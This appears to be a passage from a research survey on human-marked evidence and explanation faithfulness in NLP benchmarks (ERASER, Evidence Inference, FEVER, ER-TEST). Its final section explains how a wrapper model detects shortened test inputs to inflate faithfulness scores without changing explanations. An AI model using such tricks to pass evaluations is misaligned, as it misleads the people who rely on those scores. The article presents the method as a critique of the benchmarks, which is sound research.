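| Average passage length | 39 tokens | 40 tokens | 35 tokens |
| Share of the text marked | 1.3% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

If the 101 questions are typical, the original marks include only about a quarter of the valid passages. This estimate is rough because the samples differ and the re-marked questions may have more evidence than most. The document counts are also inconsistent, since the validation and test subsets add up to 187 documents, not 125. But neither problem is likely to explain a fourfold difference.

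Two doctors originally marked evidence for each question, so an average of 1.3 passages suggests that they often chose the same one. The average is also lower because ERASER lost some passages that had no recorded position in the text. Even if the doctors usually agreed, they may have marked only the most obvious passage and left several others unmarked.

To see how this affects scores, suppose a report states in five places that a drug shortened headaches more than a placebo did. The five passages are equally long, and the original doctor marked only the one in the abstract. One model selects that passage and another selects all five.

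| Model's selection | Reference | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The abstract passage | Original mark | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| All five passages | Original mark | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| The abstract passage | Exhaustive marks | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| All five passages | Exhaustive marks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The thorough model has a precision of 0.2 against the original mark, although everything it selected is valid evidence. Scoring against the exhaustive marks reverses the ranking. Only 152 of the 959 questions in ERASER's test set have exhaustive marks, so most of the scoring favors the model that stops after one passage.

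### One expert per document

The exhaustive marks have no agreement figure because only one person marked each document. DeYoung and colleagues thought one annotator per document was appropriate given the annotators' expertise, and expected agreement would have been high. Each annotator had passed a trial with three documents. They earned about $25 an hour, compared with about $4.30 for the crowd workers who marked BoolQ articles.

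The earlier pilot gives reason to doubt that expertise was enough for consistent annotation. Three doctors who only had to choose one of a few answers had an alpha of 0.58 before they received feedback. Marking every relevant passage is harder, since the annotator must decide where each passage begins and ends, and whether a vague restatement in the discussion counts. As Chiang and Lee noted for BoolQ, the ERASER paper omits the detailed instructions, so other researchers can't tell how such cases were settled.

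Doctors probably mark trial reports better than crowd workers would, because the reports are full of technical terms and statistics. The size of the advantage is unknown, because neither team had crowd workers mark the same reports. A comparison with BoolQ can't show it either, because the exhaustive marks here have no agreement figure to set against BoolQ's.

### What the first models could find

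The table shows the first ERASER results for this dataset.

| Model | Trained on human evidence | Label F1 | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-to-BERT pipeline | Yes | 0.708 | 0.455 | 0.468 |
| Sentence pipeline without BERT | Yes | 0.471 | 0.119 | 0.123 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | Yes | 0.461 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | No | 0.461 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The reports average 4,761 tokens, more than nine times the 512 that BERT can process at once. The BERT-to-BERT pipeline avoids this limit by processing one sentence at a time. Lei and colleagues' design has to process the whole text, so DeYoung and colleagues replaced BERT with older word representations. The resulting model found none of the marked evidence, even when they trained it on human annotations.

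The three lower label scores are no better than a model could achieve without the report. Lehman and colleagues trained a network on the questions alone, and its label F1 was 0.472. A similar network that also received the report, but had no attention mechanism, scored 0.440. Some kinds of treatment have significant effects more often than others, so the question alone helps predict the label.

BERT-to-BERT did far better on Evidence Inference than on BoolQ, where its IOU F1 was 0.052, even though the Evidence Inference texts are longer. The length of the marked passages probably explains much of the difference. In BoolQ, the marked passage is a whole paragraph. In Evidence Inference, it averages 39 tokens and a sentence averages about 31, so a single well-chosen sentence can easily pass the IOU threshold.

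The expert-marked evidence makes up about 1.3% of the text, and the attribution methods were tested on a weak classifier, with a label F1 of 0.429. Gradients and LIME had AUPRCs of 0.016 and 0.014, about the same as random scores. Attention weights had an AUPRC of 0.506, but removing the words with the highest weights barely affected the predictions.

For version 2.0, DeYoung and colleagues built a similar pipeline around a model pretrained on scientific text. Its label F1 was 0.780, compared with 0.851 when the classifier received the human-marked evidence and 0.511 when it received only the question. The pipeline selected a marked sentence about two thirds of the time.

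Some of the unmarked sentences the pipeline selected may also have been valid evidence. Averaged over the three labels, the pipeline answered 78% of questions correctly, and the classifier answered 85% correctly with human evidence. If the pipeline also got 85% right whenever it selected a marked sentence, it must have got about 63% right when it selected an unmarked one, compared with 52% for a model that saw only the question. The unmarked sentences would then have contained useful information. But this estimate is fragile, because the advantage almost disappears if the pipeline was right 90% of the time with marked sentences.

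In another test, a classifier that received the human-marked passage without the question still had a label F1 of 0.808. This suggests that a classifier can often predict the answer from the evidence without using the question to identify which treatment is the intervention. When the whole pipeline ran without the question, its score fell to 0.510, mainly because it could no longer find the right sentence.

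### Recent models answer well but may ignore the comparison

Current models do much better at answering the questions. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's small language model Qwen3-4B. The input was the title and abstract, followed by as many relevant passages as fit in 6,144 tokens. On the version 2.0 test set, the model had a label F1 of 0.925 when trained only on reports with permissive licences and 0.940 when trained on all available reports. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.867 without any training on the task. All three results exceed the 0.851 that the 2020 classifier achieved when given the human-marked evidence.

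The labels have been public since 2019, so the models may have seen some of them in pretraining. Without the report, the label F1 of Li's released model fell to 0.438, which shows that the model relies on the text. On the questions whose reports have a title, giving the model only the title raised its F1 from 0.439 to 0.533. Either the titles revealed some results or the model had memorized some of the trials.

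Li also swapped the intervention and the comparator. If liraglutide lowers the ratio relative to rosiglitazone, then rosiglitazone raises it relative to liraglutide, so the answer should change from decrease to increase. The model reversed only 67% of its increase and decrease answers. A few swaps produced odd questions because the comparator was a point in time or a baseline measurement, but excluding them raises the figure only to about 69%.

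Comparing a model's evidence with human marks would not expose this error. The sentence about liraglutide is the right evidence for both versions of the question, so a model that ignores the swap could select that sentence and get a perfect evidence score even though its answer is wrong.

The confidence of Li's model is a useful guide to its accuracy. Among the 80% of answers it was most confident about, only 2.6% were wrong. But the model doesn't return any evidence, so a medical reviewer who wanted to check one of the remaining 20% would have to find the relevant passage themselves.

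Researchers have also created broader tasks from trial reports. *Understanding Clinical Trial Reports* (2020) describes a task in which a model is given no question and must extract the interventions, outcomes and results itself. Experts annotated every comparison reported in the test abstracts, so the set of findings is exhaustive, but they did not necessarily mark every passage that supports each finding. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) introduces MedEvidence, a test of 24 language models on conclusions drawn from medical reviews. Its possible answers include "insufficient data" and "uncertain effect", which Evidence Inference lacks.

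### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

No 2026 study appears to score both the answers and the evidence of a current language model on Evidence Inference. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) did so with older models. Either the model cited paragraphs while answering, or a search method found two paragraphs afterwards. The table gives F1 for the answers and the evidence.

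| Model | Source of the evidence | Answer F1 | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Model's citations | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | Search after answering | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | Model's citations | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | Search after answering | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | Model's citations | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | Search after answering | 0.86 | 0.22 |

GPT-4's answers were equally good with either method, but its own citations matched the human-marked evidence far better than the search results did. The GPT-4 figures come from only 100 questions. The search results were also at a disadvantage because the questions average only 1.1 marked paragraphs. If one paragraph is marked, returning two can't give an F1 above 0.67, even if both are valid.

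Part of the gap between GPT-4's answer and evidence scores may also arise because the model cited valid paragraphs that the experts hadn't marked. Buchmann and colleagues had a separate model judge whether the cited text supported each answer. Better-supported answers were more likely to be correct on this dataset, which suggests that the citations were informative even when they didn't match the experts' marks.

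*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports a similar test on five datasets, in which models quoted the evidence for their labels. The strongest models could generally quote accurately, except on Evidence Inference, possibly because its reports are long. Google's Gemini had a high error rate on that dataset.

*Beyond Topical Similarity* (Vargas, Valem and colleagues, 2026) describes CERA, a search model trained on the human-marked evidence in Evidence Inference 2.0. CERA ranks short passages from a report by their relevance to a question, but doesn't answer the question. Its top passage overlapped with the marked evidence for 26% of questions, compared with 3% for the search model it was built on. Its top ten passages included 74% of the marked ones.

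Because an unmarked passage might still be useful, Vargas and colleagues had three language models, including GPT-5.4, rate the top passages from 0 to 3. CERA's first choices averaged 1.90. Even if every marked passage had received a 3, the unmarked ones would have averaged about 1.5. Many of the unmarked passages may have contained valid evidence, but the ratings may also have been too high. The original search model's first choices averaged 1.19, even though almost none of them overlapped with the marked evidence.

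Incomplete marking can also affect training. Vargas and colleagues trained CERA to rank marked passages above selected unmarked ones, some of which may have been valid evidence. They selected the unmarked passages with the most subjective language, which probably made choosing valid evidence less likely, since trial reports usually state results in neutral terms.

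## Do the human rationales pass the tests set for machines?

Researchers test a machine's explanation by deleting the words it marks, or by deleting all the others, and measuring how the model's confidence changes. In 2020, Carton and colleagues ran the same tests on human rationales. If people mark the right evidence, a model should lose confidence when that evidence is deleted and stay confident when given only that evidence.

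The tests covered SST, FEVER, MultiRC, e-SNLI, the film reviews and Wikipedia comments in which people had marked personal attacks. The researchers trained four kinds of model on each dataset: logistic regression, which gives every word a fixed weight; random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees; an LSTM, an older neural network that reads words in order; and RoBERTa. They define sufficiency as one minus the loss of confidence, so a higher score is better on both of their measures.

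Human rationales often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, their comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On five of the six datasets, they were also less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests.

Human rationales probably have higher sufficiency for the worse models because of how the metric works, rather than because human evidence suits those models better. Sufficiency depends on how much confidence a model loses when it sees only the rationale, and a model that is never very confident can't lose much. Suppose a simple classifier has a confidence of 0.65 on a full review and 0.50 on an empty page. Even an empty rationale then has a sufficiency of 0.85. If RoBERTa's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.50, the same empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.51.

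### Correcting for the model's starting point

Carton and colleagues therefore compare each score with the model's output on an empty input. Apart from limiting the results to between 0 and 1, their correction amounts to

$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = \frac{m(r)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}{m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}$$

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j}{m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}$$

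Here $m(\varnothing)_j$ is the model's confidence in class $j$ given no text, and the other symbols are as in the basic formulas. The denominator is the confidence the model gains from the full text. Normalised sufficiency is the share of that gain that the rationale alone provides, and normalised comprehensiveness is the share lost when the rationale is removed.

In the invented example below, a FEVER model given no text predicts "supported" with a confidence of 0.75, leaving 0.25 for "refuted".

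| | Supported claim | Refuted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with the full text | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Confidence with no text | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Confidence with only the rationale | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Confidence without the rationale | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Sufficiency | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.80 | 0.80 |

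The two rationales have very different original scores, but each has the same proportional effect on the model's prediction. In the real FEVER results, the correction largely removed the gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims. It also removed the simple models' general advantage in sufficiency. Its weakness is that a small denominator produces very high corrected scores, as happened with logistic regression on SST, which was seldom more than 70% confident.

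On MultiRC, removing the rationale still affected false answers more than true ones after the correction. Glockner and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their model still rejected most false answers after they deleted the marked sentences. The two teams may have deleted different text, because Carton and colleagues count the claim as part of a FEVER rationale and wrote in 2021 that the question and answer are always part of a MultiRC rationale. Removing a rationale defined this way leaves nothing to check against the passage, which would lower any model's confidence. High comprehensiveness on these two datasets is therefore weak evidence about the marked sentences.

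Scores also vary with when training stops. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency of the FEVER rationales kept fluctuating. The researchers advise against comparing uncorrected scores across models, and *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) adopts their corrected sufficiency for that reason. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle used four newer language models to run deletion tests on both human rationales and the models' self-explanations.

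### Accuracy with only the human evidence

A model can lose confidence and still give the right label. To measure accuracy directly, Carton and colleagues compared three ways of training and testing RoBERTa:

| Training text | Test text | What the result reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Ordinary accuracy |
| Full | Rationale only | The loss of the other text, plus any confusion caused by fragments |
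| Rationale only | Rationale only | The value of the evidence once the model is used to fragments |

On MultiRC, a model trained on full passages became more accurate when given only the rationale, although the sufficiency score was just 0.85. This is possible because sufficiency tracks the model's confidence in its own prediction, and lower confidence in a wrong prediction can improve accuracy.

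e-SNLI had a sufficiency of 0.77, and there the accuracy of the model trained on full text fell considerably. Training on the highlights raised accuracy above the full-text level, but the position of e-SNLI highlights helps to reveal the label, so the model may have learned to read the pattern of marks. On FEVER, the rationale alone beat the full text with at least one of the two kinds of training.

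SST had almost the same sufficiency as MultiRC, but its accuracy fell, and training on rationales did not raise accuracy above the full-text level. This may be because the rule that computed SST's rationales from phrase scores can drop a "not".

### Deleting the evidence bit by bit

A rationale that contains the whole text would pass both deletion tests perfectly. To detect unnecessary words, Carton and colleagues moved random words from each human rationale to the rest of the text, in steps of 5%, and plotted how quickly the two normalised scores fell.

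Suppose a rationale consists of two negative phrases from a film review. Omitting one hardly affects sufficiency, because the other still supports the label. But comprehensiveness falls quickly, because the omitted phrase stays in the remaining text and supports the label there. If the rationale is instead "dogs" in one sentence and "animals" in the other, omitting either word sharply lowers sufficiency. Comprehensiveness falls slowly, because one word of the pair adds little support for the label when it is left in the remaining text.

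| Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls | Interpretation | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Quickly | Redundant: several words do the same job | SST |
| Quickly | Slowly | Dependent: words work only in combination | MultiRC, e-SNLI |
| Quickly | Quickly | Brief: most words matter individually | FEVER |
| Slowly | Slowly | Irrelevant: many words don't matter | None |

In their discussion, the researchers describe the FEVER curves as a sign of irrelevant words, but under their own scheme the pattern indicates brevity. The film reviews and Wikipedia comments resemble SST.

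Redundancy is expected in SST because the algorithm collects every strong phrase. The dependence in MultiRC also fits the dataset, whose questions were meant to need several sentences. But deleting random words from a MultiRC sentence breaks both its grammar and its links to other sentences, and some of the deleted words probably come from the question. Deleting whole sentences would better test the dependence between them.

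### Incomplete evidence or a badly trained model

When a human rationale gets a low score, either the annotator left something out or the model has learned to use something else. One Wikipedia comment in the study contains two insults, but the annotator marked only one, although the task was to mark every attack. The rationale's sufficiency is a perfect 1.0, but its comprehensiveness is 0.001 because the other insult remains when the marked one is removed.

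An e-SNLI pair is harder to judge. The premise says that a man "sits" on a couch, the hypothesis says that he is "laying down" on it, and the worker highlighted "sits" and "laying". Sufficiency is 0.002, which Carton and colleagues attribute to the model not having learned that the two words conflict. But comprehensiveness is 0.999, so the model's prediction depended almost entirely on those words. Sufficiency may be low because the model needed "man" and "couch" to recognise that both sentences describe the same scene, or because the two isolated words were too unlike its training data.

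Giving people the same shortened text as the model would help to separate the explanations:

| Text shown | People | Model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale only | Can't tell the label | Loses confidence | The rationale is incomplete |
| Rationale only | Can tell the label | Loses confidence | The model uses something else or can't handle the fragment |
| Everything else | Can tell the label | Stays confident | The annotator missed some evidence |
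| Everything else | Can't tell the label | Stays confident | The model relies on a shortcut or prior knowledge |

In Jain and colleagues' study, readers judged 87% of MultiRC answers correctly from the human rationale, so incomplete evidence can't explain most of a model's failures on that dataset. Where people succeed and the model doesn't, training the model on shortened texts can show whether the fragments caused the failure. This works only if the position of the annotators' marks doesn't reveal the label.

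Sometimes the annotator and the model both make mistakes. One FEVER claim is that the media company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator did not mark the statement that Legendary has belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016. A model that Carton and colleagues built in 2021 selected that statement but still classified the claim as supported.

### Training models on human rationales

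The MultiRC result suggested that a model could become more accurate by learning to find the evidence people mark. In their 2021 study, Carton and colleagues tried this with BERT on three datasets. They started with a select-then-predict model that learns to copy the human marks, and tried four changes:

- a larger penalty for missing a marked word than for adding an unmarked one;
- selection of whole sentences;
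- tags that tell the second network which words are important, in place of deleting the others;
- skipping training rationales from which the model couldn't predict the correct label.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Rationale only" refers to an ordinary BERT model trained on full texts.

| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, rationale only | Standard select-then-predict model | Best changed model |
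|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

Training models to copy the human rationales in the standard way lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. The best modified models did better than ordinary BERT, although the gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. These models were selected from 72 combinations of settings each for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI, which favors them in a comparison with a single baseline.

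The best MultiRC model found 78% of the marked words, but fewer than half of the words it selected were marked. Skipping unhelpful rationales either didn't help or did harm, possibly because it left less training data. All three of the best models used tags, so their second network could read the entire text. They therefore gained accuracy but lost the guarantee that makes select-then-predict models attractive, which is that the prediction depends only on the selected words.

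The small gains on FEVER and e-SNLI make sense because those rationales are fragile. Even the rationales that had led BERT to the right label lost their advantage after about 10% of their words were removed on FEVER, and after 3% or 4% on e-SNLI. For MultiRC rationales as a whole, the figure was about 40%. A model would have to reproduce the FEVER and e-SNLI rationales almost perfectly to benefit from them.

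### Larger gains on unfamiliar text

A model that relies on the right words might do no better on texts like its training data, where shortcuts also work, but better elsewhere. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, examined this for explanation regularisation, a method that trains a model to get the label right and to have an explanation that resembles the human one. The training objective is

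$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER}}$$

The first term penalizes wrong labels. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes differences between the human marks and an attribution method's word scores. One version uses the average absolute difference. If three words score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 and only the first is marked, the penalty is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.23. A looser version requires only that marked words score higher than unmarked ones.

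The researchers trained models on SST with the rationales computed from phrase scores, then tested them on Amazon and Yelp reviews and on the long film reviews. They also trained models on e-SNLI and tested them on MNLI, another inference dataset. "Input × gradient" multiplies each word's gradient by its numerical representation. The sentiment figures are accuracy in percent, and the last two columns are label F1 multiplied by 100.

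| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Film reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention, absolute difference | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Input × gradient, absolute difference | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input × gradient, ranking only | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

Accuracy on SST hardly changed, and the gains of up to three points on e-SNLI were not statistically significant. On unfamiliar data, the absolute difference objective raised accuracy by about six points on the film reviews. The ranking objective had the best result on MNLI but made the sentiment model worse on every unfamiliar dataset. This harm was not visible in its SST score, so a developer who chose an objective by its results on familiar data could easily pick a harmful one.

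The inference results are also based on a weak model. Its F1 of 76.2 on e-SNLI is far below the 89.7% accuracy of ordinary BERT in the 2021 study, and its F1 of 46.2 on MNLI is not far above the score of about 33 expected from guessing.

Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which people edit texts so that the correct label changes. With input × gradient and the absolute difference, the share of film reviews for which the model classified both the original and the edited version correctly rose from 73.9% to 81.5%. For inference, it rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%.

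General word lists worked about as well as marks specific to each sentence. When the researchers marked every word found in two published sentiment dictionaries, accuracy was 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on the film reviews. The SST rationales come from people's ratings of separate phrases, so they already resemble a sentiment dictionary. The experiment doesn't show whether evidence that people chose for a particular label would teach the model more.

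Joshi and colleagues also compared the time needed for marking evidence and for labelling. Crowd workers took an average of 141 seconds to label a sentence, 110 to mark evidence for a given label, and 263 to do both. Starting with 1,000 labelled sentences, the researchers added either evidence marks or new labelled sentences. On unfamiliar data, half an hour of marking gave about the same accuracy as 24 hours of labelling, though the benefit of further marking levelled off. The calculation assumes 98 marked sentences an hour, three times what one person could do at 110 seconds each, but it overstates labelling output by the same factor.

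### Later results are less encouraging

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* repeats the sentiment experiment with 15 training runs per method, compared with three in ER-TEST. Attention-based training raised the average F1 from 91.0% to 93.1% on the film reviews and from 94.4% to 95.1% on Yelp. These gains are a quarter to a third as large as those in ER-TEST. Part of the improvement came from fewer runs doing very badly on unfamiliar text. With only three runs, one bad run of the model trained without human rationales can make the method look much better than it is.

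Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, who ran this experiment, also doubt that the gains come from relying on the marked words. After attention-based training, the attention weights in the model's last layer matched the human marks far better, and the area under the ROC curve rose from 35.6% to 78.6% on SST. Most other attribution methods gave nearly the same scores as before. One version of DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the layers, went from 58.5% to 58.4%. Training had apparently changed the last layer to meet the objective and left the rest of the model's computation much the same.

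The researchers then forced a close match and used attention rollout, which covers every layer. This time the other methods also agreed better with the human marks, so the model probably did rely more on those words. But its F1 fell by 1.5 to just over 3 points on every test set, including SST. Greater reliance on the reference evidence made the classifier worse, at least for these computed rationales.

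*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compares the same kind of training across BERT and three other models of similar size. It covers 14 tasks, including SST and e-SNLI, and guiding attention with rationales raised the average score on six to eight of them, depending on the model. The clearest success was in recognising arguments on unfamiliar topics, where BERT's F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The other models had no such gain on unfamiliar topics.

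Carton and colleagues had suggested that tests on shortened text might predict which rationales are worth training on. In the 2025 experiments, sufficiency was a poor predictor. BERT tended to gain more from training on rationales in datasets where they were more sufficient, but with only six datasets the correlation could easily be due to chance, and the other models showed little or no such pattern.

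The 2025 team compared individual texts and found that some models were more accurate where the rationale was less sufficient. They conclude that sufficiency mainly reflects the influence of the surrounding text. Some of this pattern, however, results from measuring sufficiency as the loss of confidence in the correct label. A model can lose 0.6 only if it started with at least 0.6, which on a task with two labels means its original prediction was right.

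In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) also tested human rationales as training data. They trained models on 87,252 pathology reports to identify where a cancer began, then added either 96,679 short passages that specialists had highlighted, each as a separate training example, or the same number of further labelled reports. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, F1 averaged over the cancer sites.

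| Model | Original reports | With added rationales | With added reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical Longformer | 0.885 (0.567) | 0.888 (0.571) | 0.903 (0.611) |
| Clinical Longformer with phrase-level attention | 0.900 (0.597) | 0.904 (0.617) | 0.908 (0.625) |

Adding reports helped both models more than adding rationales did, and filtering out the least sufficient rationales gave inconsistent results. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling new reports if accuracy is the goal. Their comparison holds the number of examples equal, but not the time specialists need to produce them. They also tested the models only on reports from the same three cancer registries as the training reports, whereas the ER-TEST results suggest that rationales would help more on reports from elsewhere.

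## Does matching the human evidence show that the model used it?

Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative, an attribution method picks out "extraordinarily horrendous" as the reason, and a person has marked the same two words. This match shows that the model labelled the review for the right reason only if the attribution method correctly identified what the model relied on. Comparing the explanation with human marks can't test that, because the comparison doesn't involve the model.

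| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the words people marked | High agreement | Probably low agreement |
| The model relies on a shortcut | Low agreement | High agreement, if the method tends to pick words that look like evidence |

A high score can come from a sound model with a faithful explanation, or from a flawed model with a misleading one. Low scores are just as ambiguous. Researchers need separate evidence of faithfulness to tell these cases apart.

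### Agreement and influence in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues measured both agreement and influence for the same explanations. In the table, the first number in each pair is the AUPRC against the human rationales, and the second is comprehensiveness, averaged over several amounts of deleted text. Higher is better for both.

| Dataset | Classifier's label F1 | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random scores |
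|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.970 | 0.417 / 0.129 | 0.385 / 0.142 | 0.280 / 0.187 | 0.259 / 0.058 |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.395 / 0.105 | 0.416 / 0.180 | 0.513 / 0.437 | 0.357 / 0.081 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.235 / 0.037 | 0.232 / 0.059 | 0.291 / 0.212 | 0.244 / 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.244 / 0.036 | 0.224 / 0.077 | 0.208 / 0.213 | 0.186 / 0.029 |
| BoolQ | 0.471 | 0.525 / 0.010 | 0.072 / 0.024 | 0.073 / 0.028 | 0.074 / 0.000 |
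| Evidence Inference | 0.429 | 0.506 / −0.002 | 0.016 / 0.046 | 0.014 / 0.006 | 0.014 / −0.001 |

Only on e-SNLI and FEVER does the same method lead in both agreement with people and influence on the model, which suggests that the first is not a good sign of the second. On MultiRC, attention matches people best, but LIME's words affect the model most. Removing attention's top words has hardly more effect than removing random ones. With only LIME's top words, the model is slightly more confident than with the full passage (a sufficiency of −0.079, where lower is better). The film reviews show the same reversal, even though the classifier is very accurate there.

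On FEVER, attention is no better than random at picking the words people marked as evidence, and barely better at finding words that affect the prediction. On e-SNLI, it matches people's choices slightly better than chance, but its top words preserve the prediction less well than random words do (sufficiency of 0.583 versus 0.487, where lower is better).

Agreement with the human evidence and influence on the model differ most on Evidence Inference, where attention's AUPRC is 36 times the random score but removing its top words has no effect on the classifier's output. But this is weak evidence, because the classifier does worse than a network that was not given the trial report. The BoolQ classifier isn't much better. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of such poor models would reveal little about how a competent model uses evidence.

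Attention's high AUPRC on these two datasets may also be an artefact. If attention is spread so thinly over thousands of words that they all effectively have the same score, the precision-recall curve has only two points. One is the conventional starting point, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0. The other counts every word as evidence, which on Evidence Inference gives a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.013. The area under a straight line between them is

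$$\frac{1 + 0.013}{2} \approx 0.507$$

which is almost exactly the published 0.506. For BoolQ, where people marked about 7% of the text, the same calculation gives about 0.53, close to the published 0.525. Tied scores would also explain why attention's top words have no more effect than random ones. This is only a guess about the cause, but it makes MultiRC and the film reviews safer examples.

LIME's lead on comprehensiveness should also be treated with some caution, because LIME scores words by a procedure very similar to a deletion test. A method that defines importance differently would start at a disadvantage.

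### The case for ignoring human marks, and the replies

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of explanations or reference answers written by people, partly because a method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Suppose a FEVER model labels a true claim "refuted" because the claim contains "failed to". The human rationale is a sentence that supports the claim, so it is the wrong reference for an explanation of why the model answered "refuted". Highlighting that sentence would hide the model's mistake.

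When a model gets the right answer by a shortcut, a faithful explanation should disagree with the evidence that annotators marked, so scoring it by agreement penalizes it for being accurate. The marked evidence also depends on the annotation procedure. On SST-2, for example, changing the annotators' instructions changed which attribution method scored best.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by how well people perform with its help. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would misrepresent what the model relied on.

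One reply is that agreement with people matters in its own right. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that people are unlikely to act on an explanation they can't understand, even if it is technically correct. Their example is a radiologist who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels had an effect. Jacovi and Goldberg wouldn't object to measuring agreement with people, as long as researchers don't call it faithfulness.

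A stronger reply is that human annotations become informative once researchers have other grounds for trusting the explanation, because disagreement can then expose a flaw in the model. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) mentions image classifiers that relied on doctors' marks to predict disease, or on watermarks to recognise horses. It also cites sentiment classifiers that largely ignored the text of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". An explanation that highlighted a watermark would match human annotations poorly, but it would show a developer the model's flaw.

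This reply depends on knowing that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method is faithful for every model and input, because an explanation is simpler than the computation it describes. They would rather know how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. For example, a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for questions about a long passage.

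### Raising faithfulness scores without better explanations

The deletion tests are the obvious source of such evidence, but human rationales often score poorly on them, and the shortened texts are unlike anything in a model's training data. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this difference to get almost any score they wanted. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

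The method puts a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper contains a BERT model trained to recognise whether a text is complete, consists only of explanation words, or has had those words removed. For the two altered versions, the model also recognises which label the explanation was for, so a task with two labels has five possible cases.

| Text that the wrapper recognises | Output |
|---|---|
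| A complete text | The original classifier's prediction |
| Only the explanation words for a label | Confidence of 1 in that label |
| The text without those words | Confidence of 0 in that label |

If the original classifier is 0.7 confident that a review is positive, and 0.4 confident after the explanation words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers confidence on the shortened text to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, although the prediction and the explanation for the complete review do not change.

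The table shows comprehensiveness before and after Hsia and colleagues added the wrapper. The explanation is the top-scoring 10% of words. Label F1 stayed at 92.4 on the film reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ.

| Method | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
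| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

On the film reviews, attention rose from the lowest of the three scores to the highest. On MultiRC, even randomly chosen words had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 with the wrapper, while LIME, the best real method without the wrapper, had 0.31.

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher scores are better in their results. The wrapper raised sufficiency by an average of only 0.05 on the film reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. The film reviews left less room for improvement because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident, on average, when given only the explanation words.

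Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, but researchers also change how models respond to incomplete text for ordinary reasons, and this changes the scores. Training on shortened texts, as Hase and colleagues did, can lower comprehensiveness considerably. A difference in deletion scores between two models may therefore reflect how they handle incomplete text. Comparing several attribution methods on one unaltered model is safer, since the methods can't change the model's responses.

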